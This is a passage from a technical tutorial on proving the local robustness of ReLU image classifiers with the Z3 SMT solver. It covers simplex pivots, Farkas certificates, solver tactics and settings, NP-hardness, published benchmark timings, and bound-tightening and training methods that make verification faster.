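| After pivot 1 | 0.72 | 0.22 | −0.06 | −1 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| After pivot 2 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.12 | −1 | 0.20 | 1.12 |

At the start g is too high, and lowering h₂ corrects it. The pivot gives h₂ = g + x₁ + x₂, and substituting this into the second equation gives d = −g − 2x₂.

Now d is above its upper limit of 0.2. Since g cannot move, the second pivot solves for x₂, giving x₂ = −½g − ½d. Setting d to 0.2 raises x₂ to 0.4, above its limit of 0.38. Lowering x₂ would require raising g or d, but both are at their upper limits. The solver has therefore found that the limits g ≤ −1, d ≤ 0.2 and x₂ ≤ 0.38 cannot all hold.

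The inactive case is shorter. Z3 would continue with the rearranged equations, but we use the original ones here because they are easier to follow and lead to the same verdict. With h₂ fixed at 0, d starts at 0.5, and only changing x₂ can lower it. Setting d to 0.2 raises x₂ to 0.52, and x₂ can't be lowered because x₁ is already at its minimum of 0.72.

Dutertre and de Moura replace the strict limit s < 1 with s ≤ 1 − δ, where δ stands for a positive number too small to affect any other comparison. The solver keeps δ as a symbol and chooses a value for it only if it finds a solution.

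Because the equations stay the same from case to case, the solver can withdraw a guess by restoring the old limits, without any pivots. Earlier solvers added and removed equations as the search moved back and forth. Dutertre and de Moura tested their prototype on 1,343 standard problems with a one-hour limit for each, and it failed on 62. Among the other solvers that attempted all of them, their own earlier Yices did best, failing on 229. This work was not about neural networks, but *Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT* describes the method as the core of linear arithmetic in nearly every leading SMT solver. Bjørner and Nachmanson, in *Navigating the Universe of Z3 Theory Solvers*, confirm that Z3's newer arithmetic solver still uses it.

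### Why a contradiction adds up to a false statement

When simplex finds no solution, it also supplies a short proof of this. The three limits from the active case can be written as:

x₁ + x₂ − 1 − h₂ ≥ 0 (the second neuron is active)

h₂ + 0.2 − x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 (score B is at least score A)

0.38 − x₂ ≥ 0 (the box)

Adding the first line, the second line and twice the third cancels all the unknowns and leaves −0.04 ≥ 0, which is false. Any image that satisfied all three lines would also satisfy their sum, so no such image exists.

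By Farkas' lemma, this always works. A finite set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some of them, multiplied by positive numbers and added together, give a false inequality between constants. The multipliers are the sizes of the coefficients in the equation where simplex got stuck. In x₂ = −½g − ½d, these are 1, ½ and ½. Doubling them gives 2 for the limit on x₂ and 1 for each of the limits on g and d.

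In the inactive case, h₂ is 0 and all the multipliers are 1. The inequalities x₁ − 0.72 ≥ 0, 0.38 − x₂ ≥ 0 and 0.2 − x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 add up to −0.14 ≥ 0, which is false.

These multipliers make up a Farkas certificate, which anyone can check by multiplying and adding, without knowing how the solver found it. A full proof of an unsat answer contains many certificates, one for each arithmetic contradiction, plus the logical steps that combine the learned clauses. Z3 can record such a proof. Bjørner and colleagues describe a "farkas" rule that lists each constraint next to its multiplier, and Z3 includes a checker for these steps.

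With a recorded proof, a user needs to trust Z3 less when it answers unsat. However, Z3 supports proofs for only some of its simplification steps, and it turns off several others when a user requests a proof. Checking the proof also does not detect mistakes in the encoding.

### The exact limit and a counterexample

The same multipliers from the certificates prove that the network is robust for every ε below 0.1. For a general ε, the upper limit on x₂ is 0.3 + ε instead of 0.38, and the sum in the active case becomes 2ε − 0.2 ≥ 0, which is false for every ε below 0.1. The sum in the inactive case becomes 2ε − 0.3 ≥ 0, which is false for every ε below 0.15, and the first neuron stays active until ε reaches 0.25.

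At exactly 0.1, the image (0.8, 0.4) gives both classes a score of 0.4. A tie counts as a failure in the query, so Z3 returns sat.

At ε = 0.12, x₁ may range from 0.68 to 0.92 and x₂ from 0.18 to 0.42. The image (0.8, 0.42) is a clear counterexample, scoring 0.38 for class A and 0.42 for class B, but Simplex may return a different one. With the same variable order as before, the two pivots now end at x₁ = 0.68 and x₂ = 0.40. The solver stops there because all the limits hold, although the two classes tie at 0.28.

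The ties mentioned in the previous section arise because each pivot sets a variable exactly to one of its limits, and the negated claim is one of those limits. Bjørner and colleagues note that Z3 has no setting for closely controlling the values in a solution. Requiring `h2 + 0.2 >= h1 + 0.04` forces x₂ up to 0.42, which gives class B the largest lead possible in this box.

### Exact fractions

Z3 calculates with exact fractions, so rounding cannot hide a contradiction by turning −0.0000001 ≥ 0 into 0 ≥ 0, or create one where none exists.

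In *On using floating-point computations to help an exact linear arithmetic decision procedure*, Monniaux (2009) observes that exact simplex is fast when each constraint has few variables and small coefficients, as is typical in program analysis, but slow when constraints have many variables and large coefficients.

MNIST queries are of the second kind. A network with 32-bit weights stores 0.05 as 13,421,773/268,435,456, and every hidden neuron's equation can contain 784 such fractions. A pivot that swaps one pixel with one neuron's sum has to substitute the pixel's new equation into the equations of the other 31 neurons. This means multiplying fractions about 24,000 times, and the products tend to have more digits than the factors.

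Ordinary linear programming software uses rounded numbers. Bjørner and colleagues call the overhead of exact arithmetic impractical for standard linear programming. They built a floating-point version of Z3's simplex but could not make it backtrack efficiently enough to be practical.

### Tactics

Before the search begins, Z3 simplifies the query. It does this with tactics, which are procedures that turn a problem into one or more simpler problems. Z3 has more than 100 of them, and a user can chain them together:

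```python
t = Then("simplify", "propagate-values", "solve-eqs",
         "elim-term-ite", "smt")
s = t.solver()
s.set("timeout", 600000)      # ten minutes, in milliseconds
s.add(net + box + [fails])
answer = s.check()
print(answer)
if answer == unknown:
    print(s.reason_unknown())
```

The tactic `simplify` rewrites the arithmetic in a simpler form, and `propagate-values` replaces each unknown whose value is known with that value. `solve-eqs` uses an equation to remove an unknown. The query defines every sum and score with an equation, so `solve-eqs` can remove many of the unknowns that the encoding added, and the extra names in the code add little work for the solver.

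`elim-term-ite` replaces each if-then-else inside a sum with a new unknown and turns the two cases into clauses about that unknown. Microsoft's *Tactics Summary* recommends it wherever possible over `blast-term-ite`, which moves each if-then-else outside the sum, so that a + (b or c) becomes (a + b) or (a + c). With `blast-term-ite`, a score that adds up 32 ReLUs could turn into 2³² separate sums, which is the list of cases that DPLL(T) is designed to avoid writing out.

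The last tactic, `smt`, runs the search loop described above. Without it, the chain only simplifies the query. According to Microsoft's *Tactics*, a chain of tactics returns sat if nothing remains to be solved, unsat if only the constant "false" remains, and unknown otherwise. A user who forgets `smt` will probably get unknown within seconds, a result that doesn't indicate how hard the query is.

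The benefit of a custom chain is hard to predict. Bjørner and colleagues call choosing tactics an experimental craft and suggest trying tactics on small instances first. In their main example, a tool that checks compiler optimisations, a custom chain was ten times faster than the standard one on some of the larger problems. Those problems mix several theories in an unusual way, whereas a ReLU query is plain linear arithmetic, so I expect a smaller gain for ReLU queries.

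Reusing one solver object can make a larger difference. Z3 switches to an incremental mode after the first `check()` or after a `push()`, which marks a point to return to. This mode skips some simplifications, including `solve-eqs`. If the same solver tests nine rival digits in a row, the first query may be quick and the rest slow. Creating a new solver for each query avoids this but discards the clauses learned so far.

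### Settings for the search

Microsoft also lists the settings of the search itself. These are the most relevant ones for a ReLU query:

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `smt.arith.solver` | 6 | Selects the newer linear solver; 2 selects an older simplex |
| `smt.arith.propagation_mode` | 1 | Derives comparisons from known limits; 0 turns this off |
| `smt.case_split` | 1 | Decides which comparison to guess next |
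| `smt.phase_selection` | 3 | Decides whether to try true or false first |
| `smt.random_seed` | 0 | Changes the random choices in the search |
| `smt.max_conflicts` | 4,294,967,295 | Stops the search after this many contradictions |

None of these settings should change a sat answer to unsat or the reverse. They can greatly affect the solving time, as can details with no logical meaning, such as the names of the unknowns. Running a hard query with several seeds at once and taking the first definite answer can therefore save time. If one seed gives sat and another unsat, Z3 has a bug, and running the network on the counterexample will usually show which answer is wrong.

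### Unknown answers and timeouts

For a ReLU query, Z3 should return "unknown" only when it reaches a limit. If the query goes beyond linear arithmetic, "unknown" can have another cause. For instance, Z3 accepts formulas with exponentials, but Bjørner and colleagues state that it has no reasoning support for them. If a query with softmax returns "unknown", more time probably won't help. `reason_unknown()` returns a short explanation that often shows which cause applies.

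A time limit also makes results hard to repeat, because a query that finishes within the limit on one computer may exceed it on another. The `rlimit` setting instead limits the number of basic operations. Wintersteiger explains in *what is the relation between options rlimit and timeout* that this count is the same on every run of the same Z3 binary but may change between versions. A published result should therefore give both the `rlimit` value and the Z3 version.

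The command-line option `-T` prints "timeout" and ends the whole process, whereas the limit on a single query should return unknown and let the next query start, according to a bug fix in Libre-Chip's copy of the Z3 code. The fix addressed a part of Z3 that kept running past the single-query limit until `-T` stopped it. For a long batch of images, it is safest to run each query in its own process and set both limits.

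If Z3 stopped after step 3 of the worked example, it would already have shown that any counterexample must leave the second neuron inactive, but its answer, "unknown", would not include this. A user can keep such partial results by splitting the query by hand into one that requires the neuron's sum to be at least 0 and another that requires it to be below 0. If the first returns unsat and the second times out, the user still knows that any counterexample must leave the neuron inactive.

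A definite answer at one ε also applies to some other values. A proof at 0.08 covers every smaller box around the same image, and a counterexample at 0.12 lies in every larger one. If Z3 returns unknown at 0.10, the result gives no information about smaller or larger boxes. A binary search that runs into timeouts therefore ends with a range for the distance to the nearest counterexample, here from 0.08 to 0.12.

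Suppose Z3 returns unsat for 60 of 100 test images, sat for 25 and unknown for 15. The network is then locally robust on at least 60 and at most 75 of them. Reporting 60% as "the robustness" would treat every unknown as a counterexample. Leaving the unknowns out would give 60 of 85, or 71%, which assumes that the network is robust on the undecided images at the same rate as on the decided ones.

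## Why solving time grows so fast

The NP-completeness of ReLU queries, mentioned in the first section, is a worst-case result. How long a particular query takes depends largely on how many neurons are unstable and how much work each combination of cases requires.

### Logic built from ReLUs

A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. An NP problem is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it quickly. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for all of them, but nobody has found one.

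A standard NP-complete problem is 3-SAT. It starts from a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Katz and colleagues turn any such list into a ReLU network. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and small pieces of network do the logic:

- "not" is 1 − x
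- "or" is 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)
- "and" adds up the outputs of all n clauses, and the query requires the total to be n

The "or" needs the ReLU to keep its output at 0 or 1. If all three inputs are 0, the ReLU gives 1 and the output is 0. If one or more inputs are 1, the sum inside the ReLU is zero or negative, so the ReLU gives 0 and the output is 1. Without the ReLU, the output would be x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and one clause with three true inputs could make up for two false clauses in the final total.

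*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) gives an example with three clauses: (a or b or c), (not a or b or not c), and (not b or c or d). If b and c are true and the others false, each clause outputs 1 and the total is 3. If only b is true, the last clause outputs 0 and the total is 2. A solver that can decide whether the total can reach 3 has solved the 3-SAT problem.

### Two gaps in the proof

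The construction works as long as every input is 0 or 1, but a network also accepts values in between, such as 0.5. Katz and colleagues therefore add a subnetwork for each input x that computes ReLU(δ − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + δ), where δ is a small constant, and require its output to lie between 0 and δ. This should force every input close to 0 or 1.

Sälzer and Lange show that it does not. With δ = 0.1, any input between 0.1 and 0.9, such as 0.5, gives an output of 0, which is allowed. If every input is 0.5, every negated input is 0.5 too, so the three inputs of each clause add up to 1.5 and each "or" outputs 1. Because of this mistake, every list of clauses, even a contradictory one, would become a query with a solution.

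Their repair requires ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ to equal 0. The two ReLUs add up to the distance between x and ½, which is ½ only when x is 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues also corrected this in a later version of their paper.

The other gap concerns the short proof that membership in NP requires. Katz and colleagues propose the counterexample itself, since anyone can check it by running the network. But they give no limit on how many digits its pixel values might need, so the proof might not be short. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern, which takes one bit per ReLU. Fixing the pattern leaves only a linear problem, which can be solved in polynomial time. The missing limit on the digits follows from the same argument. Sälzer and Lange accepted that the theorem was true but doubted that the published proof established it.

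Z3 works in much the same way as this second proof, in which the difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Each added ReLU multiplies the number of linear problems to solve. If the number of ReLUs is fixed, so is the number of patterns, and solving time grows only polynomially with the number of pixels because extra pixels just make each linear problem larger.

### Hardness with one hidden layer

Even a network with one hidden layer can be hard to verify. Sälzer and Lange encode a 3-SAT problem with n variables and m clauses as a network with a single hidden layer of 2n + m ReLUs and one output. The output is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true.

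Adding a second score that always equals n/2 turns their network into a robustness query. The query starts from the image in which every pixel is 0.5. The original output for this image is 0, so the constant score is higher. With ε = 0.5, the input box contains every possible image, and a counterexample exists exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. Local robustness is therefore NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, such as the 784-32-10 classifier.

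Sälzer and Lange prove that the general problem remains NP-hard even when all weights and biases are limited to three values (one negative number, zero and one positive number).

### What the theorem predicts for trained networks

The theorem concerns how worst-case solving time grows with network size. It doesn't predict the solving time for any particular network. The networks in the proof encode logic puzzles, and there is no reason to expect training on digits to produce networks like them. Katz and colleagues expect poor worst-case performance but note that SAT and SMT solvers often do reasonably well in practice on problems that are just as hard in theory.

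The theorem implies that no future version of Z3 will be fast on every ReLU network unless P = NP, which is still an open question. Nothing guarantees that a trained network is one that Z3 can verify quickly.

Proving robustness should also take longer than finding a counterexample, and the measurements below are consistent with this. A counterexample is a short proof of sat, but no known form of proof is always short for unsat, and Z3's unsat proofs can contain a huge number of certificates.

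### Unstable neurons

Only unstable neurons force a solver to consider both cases. As the first section showed, the weighted sum of a neuron in the first hidden layer can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The neuron is unstable if that change is enough to move its weighted sum past zero.

The same 784 weights have an average size of 0.05, so their sizes add up to 39.2. For illustration, suppose the 32 sums on the original image are spread evenly between −4 and 4.

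| ε | Largest change to a sum | Unstable neurons | Combinations of their cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.39 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.03 | 1.18 | 9 | 512 |
| 0.05 | 1.96 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 0.1 | 3.92 | 31 | 2.1 billion |

The number of unstable neurons grows in proportion to ε, so the number of combinations of their on/off states grows exponentially. Real queries are somewhat easier because a black pixel can only get brighter, which narrows the neurons' input ranges, and because some combinations don't occur for any input in the box.

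Depth makes the ranges wider. At ε = 0.01, each of the 32 neurons in the first hidden layer can change by up to 0.39. A neuron in a second hidden layer, with 32 incoming weights of average size 0.2, could change by up to 32 × 0.2 × 0.39 = 2.5, more than six times as much. This overstates the true range, because the first-layer neurons share the same pixels and no single image moves all of them to their extremes. But a solver has to treat a neuron as unstable until it has proved that the neuron is stable.

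*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* measured the effect on MNIST at ε = 0.1. Its figures are averages per image for a mixed-integer solver, not Z3.

| Network | ReLUs | Possibly unstable | Rival digits ruled out early | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
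| Small convolutional, trained on attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| Fully connected, trained on attacks | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s |
| Fully connected, trained for provable robustness | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |

The total number of ReLUs predicts solving time poorly. The network with 500 ReLUs took almost seven times as long as the one with 48,064. The two small convolutional networks have identical architectures, but the one with 4.5 times as many unstable neurons took 39 times as long.

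The number of unstable neurons doesn't fully explain solving time. The large convolutional network and the slowest network each have about 300, but their times differ by a factor of seven. In the slowest network, the solver could not rule out any of the nine rival digits in advance. The exponential count also greatly overestimates how fast this solver's time grows. Going from 121 to 546 unstable neurons multiplies the possible combinations by 2⁴²⁵, but the time rose only 39-fold.

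A comparison of five networks can't separate these causes cleanly. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) offers more direct support by training networks to have fewer unstable neurons so that a mixed-integer solver finishes sooner.

### Undecided ReLUs have no limits

The plain if-then-else encoding constrains a neuron's value h only through its two cases, so until Z3 chooses one of them, h can be any number, even a negative one. Mixed-integer solvers avoid this handicap.

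Suppose Z3 is checking whether the score for 3 can exceed the score for 7 in the 784-32-10 network, and it has chosen cases for 31 of the 32 hidden neurons. The last neuron's output, h₃₂, almost certainly has different weights in the two scores, so a large enough positive or negative value makes the score for 3 higher. Simplex finds such a value, so it reports no contradiction. The same happens if Z3 has chosen cases for only 20 neurons or for none.

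A contradiction with the negated claim can therefore appear only after Z3 has assigned a case to every ReLU, and its explanation must include all of those cases. The clause that Z3 learns from it rules out only one activation pattern. Shorter clauses, like the one about neurons 3, 8 and 17 in the previous section, can come only from combinations that no image in the box produces. To prove robustness for a network with one hidden layer, Z3 needs at least one contradiction for every activation pattern that occurs in the box, unless the query or Z3's simplifications bound h.

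With such limits, the search could stop much earlier. If the decided neurons leave the score for 7 ahead by 1, and the undecided ones can change the margin by at most 0.4, the search can skip their cases.

Katz and colleagues make the same criticism more generally. If ReLUs are written with "or", the SAT engine has to list the cases. They report that this happens in practice as well as in theory, and conclude that the approach suits only very small networks.

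A query with a counterexample can escape most of this work, because Z3 stops at the first pattern that contains one.

### Long equations and long fractions

Each case is also slow to check. According to Katz and colleagues, a large network can require millions of pivots, and exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower than floating-point arithmetic.

Two sums with three-digit weights show how a pivot lengthens the fractions:

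s = 0.213a + 0.357b

t = 0.481a + 0.129b

If a pivot swaps a with s, the coefficient of b in the second equation changes from 129/1000 to −1202/1775. The new fraction combines products of the old weights, and its denominator is no longer a power of ten.

After 32 swaps, the numerators and denominators can contain products of 32 or more weights. A 32-bit weight has 24 significant binary digits, so a product of 32 such weights has about 768. That is more than 230 decimal digits, compared with about 16 for an ordinary double-precision number. Every first-layer equation in an MNIST query can contain hundreds of these fractions.

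There is a limit to how long the fractions can grow. Once Z3 has reduced them, their length depends on which variables have changed places, not on the number of pivots. The number of equations limits how many variables can change places, so larger networks, which have more equations, allow longer fractions.

### Three neurons and 27 hours

The earliest measurements are for networks with smooth activation functions. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella trained a network with three hidden sigmoid neurons to predict one coordinate of a robot arm's position from its six joint angles. They used the interval encoding described earlier and the solver HySAT to check that the prediction always stayed between −0.65 and 0.65 metres.

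| Interval width | Variables | Clauses | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 599 | 2,501 | 0.13 s |
| 0.05 | 5,273 | 29,322 | 30 s |
| 0.005 | 50,774 | 443,400 | 96,116 s (27 hours) |

All three runs proved the same property of the same network. From each run to the next, the number of variables grew about ninefold and the number of clauses 12- to 15-fold, while the solving time grew more than 200-fold and then more than 3,000-fold. The hundredfold growth that Urban and Miné mention refers to the product of the variable and clause counts. A network with few neurons can therefore still take a long time to verify if each neuron has many cases. A ReLU has only two cases, so little can be inferred from these times about ReLU networks with three neurons.

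A follow-up, *Checking Safety of Neural Networks with SMT Solvers* (Tacchella, 2011), compared several general-purpose solvers and found such encodings hard for all the leading ones. Pulina and Tacchella (2012) then published a more extensive comparison. According to Katz and colleagues, this line of work could handle at most 20 hidden neurons.

### Z3 on aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues tested general-purpose solvers on two of the 45 ReLU networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, five output scores, and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. They wrote eight simple queries, each to check whether one score could reach a given value, and all eight had solutions. They encoded each ReLU as an if-then-else for the SMT solvers and gave every solver four hours per query.

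| Solver | Solved | Times |
|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 0 of 8 | |
| CVC4 | 0 of 8 | |
| Yices | 2 of 8 | 1 s, 37 s |
| MathSAT | 2 of 8 | 2,040 s, 9,780 s |
| Gurobi (mixed-integer) | 3 of 8 | 1 s each |

Reluplex finished all eight. They blame the SMT solvers' results on exact arithmetic and on the lack of direct support for ReLUs.

Gurobi calculates with floating-point numbers, yet it timed out on every query that required splitting into cases, so exact arithmetic can't be the only reason solving time grows so fast. The comparison put Gurobi at a disadvantage, however, because its big-M encoding used the same very large constant for every ReLU instead of bounds fitted to each neuron.

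These results are a weak guide to how Z3 performs on MNIST today. The paper dates from 2017 and doesn't list solver versions, and Z3 has since gained a new linear arithmetic solver. The networks tested also have 300 ReLUs, far more than a 784-32-10 classifier, but only five inputs, which keep the first layer's equations short and limit its activation patterns. Fifty neurons with the same five inputs can produce at most about 2.4 million activation patterns, whereas with 784 inputs they can produce all 2⁵⁰.

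### Z3 on MNIST networks

Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, ran Z3 on complete MNIST networks to check equivalence rather than robustness, meaning whether two ReLU networks always give equivalent outputs. "Equivalent" could mean identical scores, scores that differ by less than a set amount, or the same predicted digit. They used a laptop with 12 GB of memory and limited each check to ten minutes, except when comparing a network with itself.

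| Networks compared | Neurons per hidden layer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, two identical copies | 10 | unsat in under 3 s |
| One hidden layer, two identical copies | 2,000 | unsat in 467 to 512 s |
| One hidden layer against two | 10 to 200 | sat in 2 to 120 s; one check of 20 ran out of memory |
| One weight changed | 10 | scores close: unsat in 30 s; same digit: timeout |
| Two weights changed | 10 | timeout on all three checks |

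Here unsat means that the networks are equivalent. A long formula does not by itself make solving slow. When Z3 compared identical copies of a network, it handled more than six million unknowns in about eight minutes, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the size of the network. Z3 probably simplified the two copies to the same expressions, which left almost no cases to try.

Z3 could not finish comparing two networks in ten minutes, even though they differed in only two of their 7,960 weights and biases. Each network had only ten hidden neurons, and at least eight were the same in both, which leaves at most 12 distinct neurons and 2¹² = 4,096 activation patterns. So few patterns are unlikely to take ten minutes unless each one is slow to check. The encoding may be part of the reason, since it used about 32,000 unknowns where the one described earlier would need fewer than 900. The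 check for the same digit also adds 90 alternatives, one for each ordered pair of different digits.

Eleftheriadis and colleagues also remark that Z3 found differences much faster than it proved equivalence, as the asymmetry between sat and unsat would suggest.

None of these times applies to local robustness queries. An equivalence check compares two networks over all images, so nearly every neuron may be unstable, while a robustness query involves one network and a small box of inputs. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) tests robustness on a 784-64-32-10 MNIST network, but it uses Boolector instead of Z3 and stores the weights as small integers.

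The most reliable way to estimate solving time for a particular classifier is to run Z3 repeatedly on the same few images, starting at a very small ε such as 0.001 and doubling it until Z3 starts to time out. The times for images that Z3 proves robust are the most useful, since a quick counterexample gives little idea of how long a proof would take.

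## Making the query smaller and reusing work

If a query times out, the user can often shrink it or reuse results from earlier queries. Some of these measures leave the network unchanged, so a proof still applies to it. Others replace the network with one that is easier to verify, and the proof then applies only to the replacement.

### Interval bounds

Bound propagation computes a range for every neuron before the search starts. Suppose each input xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. A positive weight gives its smallest product at lᵢ and a negative weight at uᵢ, so the neuron's sum lies between

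l = b + Σ max(wᵢ, 0)·lᵢ + Σ min(wᵢ, 0)·uᵢ

u = b + Σ max(wᵢ, 0)·uᵢ + Σ min(wᵢ, 0)·lᵢ

After the ReLU, the value lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u), and these two numbers bound the input to the next layer. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always active and h = z. If u is at most 0, then h = 0. Only the remaining neurons are unstable and need an if-then-else.

In the two-input network from the worked example, with ε = 0.08, these ranges show that the first neuron is always active but leave the second unstable. The intervals alone don't prove robustness. The margin is h₁ − h₂ − 0.2, and the worst values of h₁ and h₂ give 0.34 − 0.26 − 0.2 = −0.12. No image in the box has this margin, because h₁ is smallest at x₁ = 0.72 and h₂ is largest at x₁ = 0.88. The exact search uses the same x₁ for both neurons, and it proves robustness because the true smallest margin is 0.04.

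Errors of this kind build up with depth. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* found that in the third layer of its MNIST networks, plain intervals overestimated the number of unstable neurons by up to 128.5%. A refined version, which cancels terms that pass through always-active neurons, kept the error below 36.8%. These errors don't invalidate a proof, because a neuron wrongly left unstable only gives Z3 an extra case to check.

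### The triangle relaxation

A linear relaxation replaces the two cases of an unstable ReLU with inequalities that contain both. The tightest ones for a single neuron are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of h against z, they enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The big-M encoding gives the same triangle when its binary variable can take any value from 0 to 1.

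For the second neuron of the example, l = −0.06 and u = 0.26, so h₂ ≤ 0.8125(z₂ + 0.06). Substituting z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 into the margin gives

margin ≥ 0.1875x₁ − 1.8125x₂ + 0.56375.

The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.01, at x₁ = 0.72 and x₂ = 0.38. Since this is positive, the triangle proves robustness without splitting any cases. At ε = 0.09 the triangle fails to prove robustness, although the network is still robust.

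| Method | Smallest margin at ε = 0.08 | At ε = 0.09 | Proves robustness for ε below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.12 | −0.16 | 0.05 |
| Triangle | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.083 |
| Exact search | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

A Z3 query should include the triangle in addition to the if-then-else, not as a replacement. The exact cases already imply the triangle, so adding it doesn't change the answer. But it gives undecided neurons limits that the plain encoding lacks, so Z3 can reject partial combinations of cases early.

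```python
from math import floor, ceil

def interval(W, b, lo, hi):
    L, U = [], []
    for row, bias in zip(W, b):
        l = u = Fraction(bias)
        for w, p, q in zip(row, lo, hi):
            w = Fraction(w)
            l += w * (p if w >= 0 else q)
            u += w * (q if w >= 0 else p)
        L.append(Fraction(floor(l * 1000), 1000))
        U.append(Fraction(ceil(u * 1000), 1000))
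    return L, U

lo = [Fraction(max(0, p - eps)) for p in x0]
hi = [Fraction(min(1, p + eps)) for p in x0]
L, U = interval(W1, b1, lo, hi)

relus = []
for j in range(32):
    if L[j] >= 0:
        relus.append(h[j] == z[j])
    elif U[j] <= 0:
        relus.append(h[j] == 0)
    else:
        relus += [h[j] == If(z[j] >= 0, z[j], 0),
                  h[j] >= 0, h[j] >= z[j],
                  exact(U[j] - L[j]) * h[j]
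                      <= exact(U[j]) * (z[j] - exact(L[j]))]
```

The constraints in `relus` replace the 32 if-then-else lines of the original query. The code rounds the bounds to three decimals, lower bounds down and upper bounds up, which keeps the fractions short and the bounds valid.

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, measured how much such constraints help general-purpose solvers on 500 queries about a small network that predicts vehicle collisions. The SMT solver Yices and the mixed-integer solver Gurobi were too slow to be practical without the constraints, but much faster with them. With the constraints, Gurobi was also slightly faster than Ehlers's own verifier, Planet, on most queries. Ehlers left out Z3 because it was much slower than Yices, so the results don't show how much Z3 would gain.

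Planet also tightens the bounds by linear programming. It minimises and maximises each neuron's value subject to all the triangles, then builds smaller triangles from the results and repeats. The linear programs include the negated claim, which can settle whether more neurons are active or inactive. In the example, a counterexample needs h₂ + 0.2 ≥ h₁, and h₁ is at least 0.34. So h₂ must be at least 0.14, which makes the second neuron active and leaves no cases to split. Bounds found this way hold only for counterexamples to that claim, so reusing them for a different rival digit could produce a false proof.

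### Removing stable neurons

Fixing a neuron removes its case split but leaves its equation, with up to 784 products, in the query. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) removes the neuron as well. Its method deletes neurons that are always inactive. Always-active neurons only pass on weighted sums, so the method combines them into one weighted sum for each neuron in the next layer.

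The saving can be large when a query tests only one rival digit, because the margin is then the only output required. In the previous section's example, which used a 784-32-10 network and ε = 0.03, nine of the 32 hidden neurons were unstable. The contributions of the other 23 to the margin would combine into a single sum, leaving ten long equations instead of 32.

The reduced network gives exactly the same scores as the original for every image in the box, so proofs and counterexamples carry over. Outside the box the two may differ, so the user has to repeat the reduction for every image and every ε. Zhong and colleagues reduced an MNIST network with 1,536 ReLUs to an average of 992 in 0.14 seconds. The dedicated verifier α,β-CROWN then ran 1.12 times faster, less than the average of 1.52 times over 12 networks for MNIST and two sets of colour photographs. Z3 has no such reduction built in,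 but a user can apply it while writing the constraints.

Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, shrink networks further by not requiring the reduced network's outputs to equal the original's exactly. A proof for the reduced network still holds for the original. Their method also handles sigmoid and tanh activations.

### Training a network that is easier to verify

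The measures so far take the trained network as given, but a user who can choose the network can gain more. For example, halving the hidden layer of the 784-32-10 network to 16 neurons cuts the possible activation patterns from 4.3 billion to 65,536, though it may reduce accuracy somewhat.

*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* kept a convolutional MNIST network the same size and changed its training step by step. The verifier was MIPVerify, which uses mixed-integer programming.

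| Training, each row adding to the one above | Test accuracy | Proved robust at ε = 0.1 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| On attacked images | 99.17% | 19% | 2,970 s |
| Penalty on large weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 s |
| Weights below 0.001 set to zero | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 s |
| Little-used ReLUs removed | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |
| Reward for stable neurons | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.5 s |

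The first row covers 100 images with a limit of one hour each, and the others cover all 10,000 test images with a limit of two minutes. The different limits exaggerate the first drop in average time, but the share of images proved robust rose more than fourfold despite the shorter limit.

Zero weights drop out of the equations, which should help Z3 at least as much as it helps a mixed-integer solver, because Z3 handles long equations slowly. The method in the fourth row replaces a ReLU with 0 if fewer than 10% of the training images activate it, and with h = z if fewer than 10% leave it inactive. Unlike fixing a stable neuron, this changes the scores of some images.

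The reward for stable neurons is an extra term in the training loss, −tanh(1 + l·u), computed from each neuron's interval bounds. The term is close to −1 if l and u are 1 and 3, and close to +1 if they are −2 and 2. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes both bounds to the same side of zero. In another comparison, a heavier weight on this term reduced the number of unstable neurons by 84% and made verification 65 times faster, but lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

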